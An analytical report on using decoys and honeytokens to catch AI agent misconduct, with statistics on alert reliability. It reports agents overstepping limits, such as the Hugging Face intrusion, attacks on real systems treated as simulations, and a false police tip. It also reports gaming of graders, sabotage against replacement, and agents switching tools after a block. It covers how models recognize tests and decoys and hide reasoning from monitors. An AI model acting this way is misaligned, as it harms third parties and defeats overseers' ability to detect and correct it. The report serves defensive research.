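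Ordinary coding agents also do many things that defenders associate with attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, analyzes a week of June data from the company's security software, which blocks behavior typical of intruders. Of the blocks that coding agents triggered, counted by the number of machines affected, 56.2% were for attempts to access credentials and 28.8% were for running suspicious commands.

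Sophos describes several cases in which the agent was probably just carrying out its task. A popular add-on for Claude Code decrypted protected browser data so that the agent could control a browser, a first step that a password thief would also take. OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from the official Python website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When the security software blocked this, Codex switched to another such tool. Sophos points out that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

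These cases suggest how a harmless agent might touch a honeytoken, although none of them involved a decoy. An agent that decrypts everything in a browser would also read a fake password stored there. This would cause a false alarm if the honeytoken triggers an alert when it is read as well as when someone tries to log in with it. Sophos does not report what share of agents set off a rule.

One badly placed decoy could also cause such false alarms for thousands of agents, since they may all run the same model with the same add-on. A second alert from another copy of the model would then add little evidence of misconduct.

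### Four reasons for the same alert

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a backup program. The agent finds a fake administrator key in an old settings file and tries it. There are at least four possible reasons:

- It wants access for a harmful purpose of its own, such as copying itself to another company's computers.
- Its assigned key cannot open a folder that the backup needs, so it uses the other key without asking.
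- It is curious, in the sense that it checks what the key opens even though the repair does not require it.
- It believes the network is a simulation and the key is part of the exercise.

The alert would be the same in each case, but the company should respond differently. If the agent had a harmful purpose, that might be a reason to stop every copy of the model. An agent that was too eager to finish the repair might need narrower permissions and clearer instructions.

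An agent can cause trouble through open-ended exploration, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model may have filled in the form simply because it was on the page, and it would probably have filled in a decoy form just as readily.

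### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents can also do serious damage while pursuing an assigned task. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

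The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents working on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, used it to exchange messages, and reached the public internet through it. On July 10, an agent found 14 real Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

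If one of those 14 credentials had been a honeytoken, checking it would probably have raised an alert about 19 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed confidential data. But the alert would have shown only that someone had tried a leaked credential, not that the attacker was an AI agent trying to pass a test.

About 1,200 agents joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Even investigators with access to the agents' reasoning disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated separately with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool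 it.

METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks. This makes it hard to separate overzealousness from harmful intent. The agents apparently had no larger plan against Hugging Face, but they did real damage.

### Models that treated real systems as simulations

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a fictional network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

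Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the program before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. The model had correctly reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

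In its first report, Anthropic accepted that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The company reran Mythos 5 from points in the original attack, after editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

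Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the attack without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic attributes the original behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

If an agent uses a decoy and then says it thought the network was a simulation, its account may therefore be unreliable. The explanation could also mislead automatic monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. A honeytoken would still raise an alert, but the agent's reasoning could also mislead a person who reads it to decide whether the alert matters.

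Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model continued much less often. A decoy alert would have looked the same for both models, even though Opus 4.7 seems to have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, while Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that it might be causing harm.

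### How the incidents came to light

The table shows how long each incident lasted or went unnoticed before the organization discovered it or linked it to its own models.

| Incident | What revealed it | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, discovered by Hugging Face | Unusual activity, which language models helped to pick out from other alerts | No more than 5 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion, linked by OpenAI to its agents | An internal alert, followed by a comparison of stolen credentials | 9 days |
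| Attacks by three Claude models | A review of 141,006 test runs | Up to 3 months |
| Attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A wider search of test records | 7 months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic's test logs | 72 days |

Anthropic missed a fourth incident, the Opus 4.6 attack from January 2026, in its first review. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the police tip on September 28.

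OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's first report do not mention any decoy that raised an alert or say whether the agents passed by any decoys. The incidents therefore can't show how well decoys would have worked. OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

The nine days in the table also leave out earlier warnings. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents continued until they made the package server unavailable late on July 4. The next day, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and they took it offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents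 were back on the internet the following day.

The June alert was genuine, and staff found the correct explanation for it, but they wrongly treated that explanation as proof that the activity was harmless. Staff could easily make the same mistake with a decoy alert, for instance by closing the case once they find that the agent was working on an approved task.

### How many alerts would be real?

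As with human users, accidental touches can outnumber alerts from misconduct. Suppose a company's agents perform 100,000 tasks. Ten involve misconduct, and decoys catch eight of those. If 0.1% of the harmless tasks also touch a decoy, there will be about 100 false alarms, and only 7% of alerts will be real. If the accident rate is 0.001%, there will be about one false alarm, and 89% of alerts will be real.

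These figures are invented, but published data suggests plausible rates of misconduct. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%. The first upper limit equals the example's rate of ten in 100,000, but a task may take more than one completion. At 50 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean misconduct in up to 0.5% of tasks. The monitoring may also have missed some cases.

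Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found attacks on real organizations in six of 141,006 runs, or about four in 100,000. METR reports that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in its tests attacked Hugging Face, a far higher rate of at least 700 in 100,000. In these tests, both companies asked models to carry out attacks without the usual safeguards, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for ordinary office work.

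The next table uses these rates to show what share of alerts would be real if decoys caught 80% of misconduct.

| Tasks with misconduct, per 100,000 | 0.1% of harmless tasks touch a decoy | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 10 | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 700 | 85% | 98% | More than 99% |

The same decoys could therefore produce mostly false alarms in one month and mostly real ones in another. The OpenAI agents recruited and helped each other, so their misbehavior was not independent. A sudden burst of alerts from unrelated tasks would be more worrying than the same number spread over a year, but it could still have a harmless cause, such as a software update that makes every agent search a new folder.

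The measured rate of misconduct also depends on what counts as misconduct. Coding agents may skip tests or reviews without permission much more often than they steal credentials. Counting those shortcuts would raise the rate, but it wouldn't make a decoy alert more likely to be real, because an agent can take them without touching a decoy.

A company can measure its own accident rate by running harmless tasks with decoys in place, but confirming a very low rate takes many tasks. If 3,000 harmless tasks produce no touches, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.001%, the company would need 300,000 tasks without a touch. The test tasks would also have to resemble the agents' real work.

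### Responding to an uncertain alert

Using a decoy is stronger evidence of misconduct than reading it. An agent may read a fake key just by searching a folder, but it has to select the key to use it. Suppose agents read a decoy file in 1% of harmless tasks and use the key inside in one in a hundred of those. Over 100,000 tasks, that makes about 1,000 harmless reads and 10 harmless uses. Suppose also that ten of the tasks involve misconduct, and that the agent reads the file in nine of them and uses the key in eight. Misconduct would then account for fewer than 1% of the reads but 44% of the uses. It would make sense to record reads for later investigation and to interrupt the agent only when it uses the key.

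The interruption should be easy to undo. With an accident rate of 0.1%, the 100,000 tasks would produce about 108 alerts, of which about 100 would be false. Pausing the agent for 15 minutes each time would take up 27 hours of agent time, which most companies could tolerate. Having someone investigate each alert for half an hour would take 54 hours, or almost seven hours for each real case. Deleting the agent's work or withdrawing the model after every alert would be far more disruptive.

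A company also has to decide what happens if nobody can explain the alert in time. Ghifiardi's system restores access automatically, which gives a harmful agent another chance. OpenAI has adopted the opposite rule for the most severe alerts from its new monitoring of models' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is safer when an agent could do serious damage.

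The final OpenAI alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the underlying machines. Pausing the test within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented both.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster response to attempts to escape a test environment. A classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a task is more disruptive than pausing it, but someone can usually restart the task.

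Cutting off one agent may not be enough if it has already shared what it found. In Ghifiardi's tests, the other agents kept their access, which protected the innocent ones. At OpenAI, agents passed credentials to each other through the message board, so removing the agent that found them would not have stopped the others from using them. A company could briefly pause all agents that can communicate with the one that touched the decoy, then restore each one as it is cleared.

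Investigators can also do something with an AI agent that they can't do with a person: rerun it from just before it used the decoy, with one fact changed, as Anthropic did with its models. In the backup example, they could add a note that the administrator key belongs to another team and that the agent may not use it. If the agent then asked for help, it had probably misunderstood its permissions in the original run. If it used the key anyway, the company would have more reason to worry about the model. Investigators should repeat the test many times, because one run can be misleading. The internal research model in Anthropic's first report stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real, but in most of the later reruns it carried on.

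## What does it prove when an AI agent touches no decoy?

Most of a company's AI agents will finish their tasks without touching a decoy, and the company may want to treat this as a sign that it can trust them. Suppose the agent repairing the backup program leaves the fake administrator key alone. There are at least four possible reasons:

- It has no harmful aim, and the repair did not require the key.
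- It has a harmful aim but no need of the decoy, perhaps because its own permissions already let it copy what it wants.
- It lacks the ability. It may never have found the key, or not realized what the key could do.
- It recognized the key as a decoy and held back.

The company's logs might look the same in each case, but only the first reason is reassuring. An agent that lacked the ability might gain it with the next model update, and one that recognized the decoy might still use a real key. A harmful agent also does not always need to explore. Ghifiardi found that an attacking agent with a working route ignored every optional decoy. An untouched decoy is good evidence that an agent is harmless only if a harmful agent would probably have wanted the decoy, been able to use it, and failed to recognize it.

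### Google DeepMind's honeypots for scheming

In 2026, Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini models would scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims of their own. It gave them coding tasks in its real internal codebase for alignment research. The researchers called these tests honeypots, although they planted no fake assets or weaknesses. Each task offered an opportunity for misconduct that an aligned model would have no reason to take.

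In some tests, the model reviewed a series of code changes, fixed bugs and proposed improvements. In others, it worked as a coding agent, for example to add a feature. In one review, one of the changes upgraded the model that DeepMind's software uses to detect scheming. A misaligned Gemini model could try to keep the older detector by inventing an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

This design makes a harmful model more likely to have a use for the opportunity, at least if the model wants to weaken its own monitoring. A model with a different aim, such as copying itself to another company's computers, might find nothing useful in the same task.

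The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash, and none schemed without added prompting. The researchers then tried ten "agency" prompts, which encouraged a model to think about its situation or pursue goals with determination. Only two led to any scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

Other prompts gave the models a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro schemed more often than usual in every honeypot with goal and agency prompts. Across all the models, scheming was most common when the code monitored models like the one being tested.

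These prompted runs show that the honeypots can expose a model with a harmful goal, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro can take the opportunities they offer. This makes its good behavior without prompting more informative. The results for Gemini 3.0 Pro are harder to interpret because it often ignored the added prompts.

A prompted model is still an imperfect stand-in for a misaligned one. It may treat the hidden goal as a role to play, whereas a model that acquired a harmful aim in training might be more careful. *AutoHoney*, which placed honeypots in four production codebases, gives some reason for this concern. Its prompted models schemed substantially even for arbitrary goals such as promoting mechanical pencils, which looks more like following instructions than pursuing their own aims.

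DeepMind considers an unprompted model taking the bait to be strong evidence of misalignment. It concludes more cautiously from the models' good behavior that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned." In a separate set of simulated tests, the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the simulation tried to provoke them. DeepMind attributes this misbehavior mainly to role-playing and to excessive pursuit of assigned goals.

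The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness and found little, most of it in response to the goal and agency prompts rather than the coding tasks. This is plausible, since the tasks closely resembled the models' real work at Google. But they measured only awareness that the models showed without being asked, and they expect direct questions would have produced higher figures.

The UK AI Security Institute found much more test awareness in similar tests when it asked a model to tell a test transcript from a comparable real one. DeepMind's researchers consider that result an upper bound, because a model can spot a test more easily when it knows that one of two transcripts is a test than when it sees the test alone. They also note that the institute had to adapt outside code to resemble a company's internal code, and that Claude models tend to be more aware of tests than Gemini models.

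A model that recognizes a test may still take the bait. Gemini models were more likely to scheme when they thought the researchers were testing their ability to scheme. In *AutoHoney*, awareness of the test usually suppressed scheming, but some models recognized the test and still took the bait. OpenAI describes a similar problem, in which a model may recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction.

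### How well models recognize tests

Recognizing a test is different from recognizing a decoy. An agent may know that it is doing real work and still notice that one key looks planted, or it may believe the whole network is a simulation without suspecting any particular key. Either kind of recognition can make untouched decoys misleading evidence.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413 records) or real use (333 records). Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

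Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what the models would notice without being asked. The bound holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the choice of records. Every model judged real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the least test-like, so part of what the models detect is writing style. Newer models may recognize tests more reliably.

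Models don't always mention what they recognize. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

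Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 spontaneously mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far. It also found that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use.

It is harder to tell whether a model recognized one particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. They consider this an easy case because their model relied on obvious cues. A company therefore can't yet look inside a model and rule out that it silently recognized a test.

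Evidence is mixed on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increases covert harmful behavior and that adding awareness reduces it. But Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing statements of such awareness had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. The effect may be larger when a model can act than when it only answers questions.

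A recent OpenAI result shows how hard it can be to interpret good behavior. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's failures are a better check on the test than DeepMind's prompted runs, because they show that the test can catch a model that nobody gave a harmful goal.

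Astra could still have earned its perfect score by recognizing the test. OpenAI also built a honeypot from some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in the software that runs the test. Astra never tried to take that flag, but in about half of the runs it reasoned about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

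### How often agents recognize honeypots

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether attacking agents recognize honeypots. The honeypots imitated 16 small web applications, such as a forum and a login service, and a language model wrote their replies. The agents were told that the application might be a honeypot and that they should report it and leave if they thought it was.

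The researchers tested each of four agents against honeypots run by five language models. Two of the agents were models running in the researchers' own simple agent program, and the other two were commercial coding agents.

| Attacking agent | Recognition rate, lowest to highest | Average recognition rate | Average requests sent to the honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, simple program | 15–28% | 22% | 71 |
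| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple program | 3–19% | 11% | 63 |
| Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash | 38–60% | 49% | 85 |
| Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4–31% | 15% | 96 |

The overall average was 24%. Gemini CLI's rate was higher partly because it was too quick to suspect any application, since it also mistook about 26% of real ones for honeypots. Agents often cited replies that contradicted earlier ones as signs of a honeypot. They also cited slow replies, and typical honeypots took 3 to 14 seconds to respond. Both problems could shrink as defenders use faster and more capable models.

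In most cases, the agents recognized simpler honeypots, which replied according to fixed rules. This fits the surveys that found thousands of honeypots on the internet easy to identify. When Vero and colleagues told the honeypot's language model to try to manipulate the attacker with hidden instructions, the average recognition rate doubled to 50%.

In these tests, the agents had to interact with the application before they could judge whether it was a decoy, so a 24% recognition rate does not mean that 24% of agents would avoid setting one off. Even the simple honeypots received an average of 31 requests, and the first would have been enough to raise an alert.

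An agent is more likely to avoid a decoy if it can inspect it without raising an alert. For example, it can read a fake Amazon key in a file, consider whether the key looks planted, and decide not to use it. In such cases, knowing about decoys may help a great deal. Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents briefed on honeypots identified 97% of them, compared with 19% for unbriefed agents. An agent that identifies a decoy by touching it could also warn other agents to avoid it.

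### How much silence can rule out

As with accidental touches, a company that sees no touches in 3,000 independent tasks can be about 95% confident that the touch rate is below 0.1%. If each task has a probability *p* of a touch, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and lower when *p* is higher. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of tasks.

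The company cares more about the rate of misconduct than the rate of decoy touches. If the agent misbehaves in a share *m* of tasks, and touches a decoy with probability *d* when it does, then it touches decoys in a share *m* × *d* of tasks. Since that share is at most 0.1%, the rate of misconduct is at most 0.1% divided by *d*.

| Chance that misconduct touches a decoy (*d*) | Upper limit on misconduct after 3,000 silent tasks |
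|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0%, because the agent always recognizes decoys and avoids them | No limit |

The silent tasks contain no information about *d*, so the company has to estimate it separately. It could give some test agents a harmful goal, as DeepMind did, and count how many touch a decoy. If 10 of 20 did, the best estimate would be 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 27%. Using 27% would raise the upper bound on misconduct from 0.2% to almost 0.4%. The test agents might also be less careful than an agent with a harmful aim of its own.

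An average value of *d* can hide the most dangerous cases. Suppose an agent touches a decoy in 90% of cases of careless misconduct and in no cases of careful misconduct. The 3,000 tasks without a decoy touch would then put an upper bound of about 0.11% on the rate of careless misconduct, but no bound on the rate of careful misconduct.

Collecting more tasks in which the agent touches no decoy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company first puts the chance that its model has a harmful aim at 10%, and expects such a model to misbehave in one task in 1,000 and touch a decoy half of those times. If we ignore accidental touches, 3,000 tasks without a touch should lower the 10% to about 2.4%.

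Now suppose the company thinks that a model with a harmful aim has a 50% chance of recognizing and avoiding every decoy. The same run of tasks with no decoy touched would reduce the 10% only to about 6.4%, and no number of such tasks could bring it below 5.3%. To become more confident than that, the company would need evidence that the model can't recognize the decoys.

### Why 3,000 copies are not 3,000 trials

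The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Asking 3,000 people a question gives much more information than asking one person 3,000 times, and running copies of the same model is closer to the second case. If one copy ignores a decoy during a task, other copies given nearly the same task will probably ignore it too. A model's output varies somewhat at random, so each repetition still adds a little information.

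Survey statisticians use a correction for a similar problem. If tasks come in groups of *k*, and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group, then *n* tasks provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. The table applies this correction to 3,000 silent tasks, with 100 repetitions of each of 30 task types.

| Correlation within each type of task | Equivalent independent tasks | Upper limit on touch rate | Upper limit on misconduct if half of it touches a decoy |
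|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 19% |

Even a weak correlation between the copies' behavior makes the limit about ten times higher. A company can't estimate this correlation from tasks in which no copy touched a decoy, but it could measure how similarly copies behave in test runs where some of them do.

Varied tasks are therefore more useful than extra repetitions, especially if a model misbehaves only in rare situations. In DeepMind's simulated tests, Gemini models committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs when they summarized a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced this to 0.2%. A company could run thousands of ordinary spreadsheet tasks without discovering the problem.

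### Deterring agents and measuring them

A company could tell its agents that some of the credentials and files they encounter are decoys. An agent with a harmful aim might then leave every suspicious credential alone, including the real ones. The warning would reduce harm, but it would also make the agent's good behavior weaker evidence about its aims.

The resulting figures could be misleading. Suppose the announcement halves misconduct but also makes agents much better at avoiding decoys.

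| Per 100,000 tasks | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with misconduct | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that misconduct touches a decoy | 50% | 10% |
| Misconduct caught by decoys | 50 | 5 |
| Misconduct missed by decoys | 50 | 45 |

Alerts would fall by 90%, but misconduct would fall by only half, because the number of cases the decoys missed would barely change. A company that judged the announcement by the drop in alerts would greatly overestimate its benefit.

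The size of any deterrent effect is uncertain. Tracebit's warnings made attacking agents much less successful, but those agents were told to attack, so the result doesn't show how a company's own agents would respond. Announcing decoys could also make agents doubt that their surroundings are real. Anthropic notes that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for tests. An agent that suspects a test might behave more carefully, or it might reason that nothing it does has real consequences, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

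A company could learn more by announcing the decoys in a randomly chosen half of its tasks. It would need to measure misconduct in both halves by another method, such as having people review a sample of complete records, because fewer alerts could mean either that the agent misbehaved less or that it got better at avoiding decoys.

The company could also announce one set of decoys to discourage misuse and keep another set secret to measure it. The announcement would still make agents more suspicious of the secret decoys, so the company would need to estimate *d* again with test agents that had read it.

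### When accounts of decoys become training data

Agents may learn about decoys in training, even if their company doesn't mention them. The training text can include product manuals, incident reports and research papers on how to recognize honeypots. Training could then have some of the same effect as briefing an agent.

This kind of knowledge may develop early in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signs that distinguished tests from other situations in all six openly available models it examined. In the Olmo models, whose developers release versions from each stage of training, these signs were present before the models learned to act as assistants. The next stage, training on example answers, strengthened them.

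Training documents can also change what a model does with its knowledge. Donnelly and colleagues began their experiment by training Qwen on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that mark their answers during tests. Qwen then started to mark its own answers when it recognized a test. Documents that describe models detecting and avoiding decoys might teach a model to avoid decoys too, although the experiment did not involve any.

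Training documents can also have a more useful effect. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes training models on documents about helping evaluators form accurate beliefs. In five of the paper's comparisons, this closed 70 to 100% of the gap between behavior in tests and in normal use. If the same approach worked for decoys, a model might recognize one and still behave as it would with a real credential. A company would have to verify this, because a model with a harmful aim could learn to appear cooperative.

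A company would spoil its decoys most directly by training a model on the alerts they produce. If training penalizes every touch, the model may learn to avoid misconduct, to avoid decoys, or both, and the alerts would disappear whichever it learned. The company could keep some decoy designs out of training and use only those to judge the result.

General knowledge of decoys will be harder to keep out of training data than the details of a particular deployment. A company can replace its decoys regularly and exclude its alert logs and test records from the data used to train future models. It would still need to estimate *d* again for each new model, because the model may have learned to recognize decoys that fooled its predecessor.
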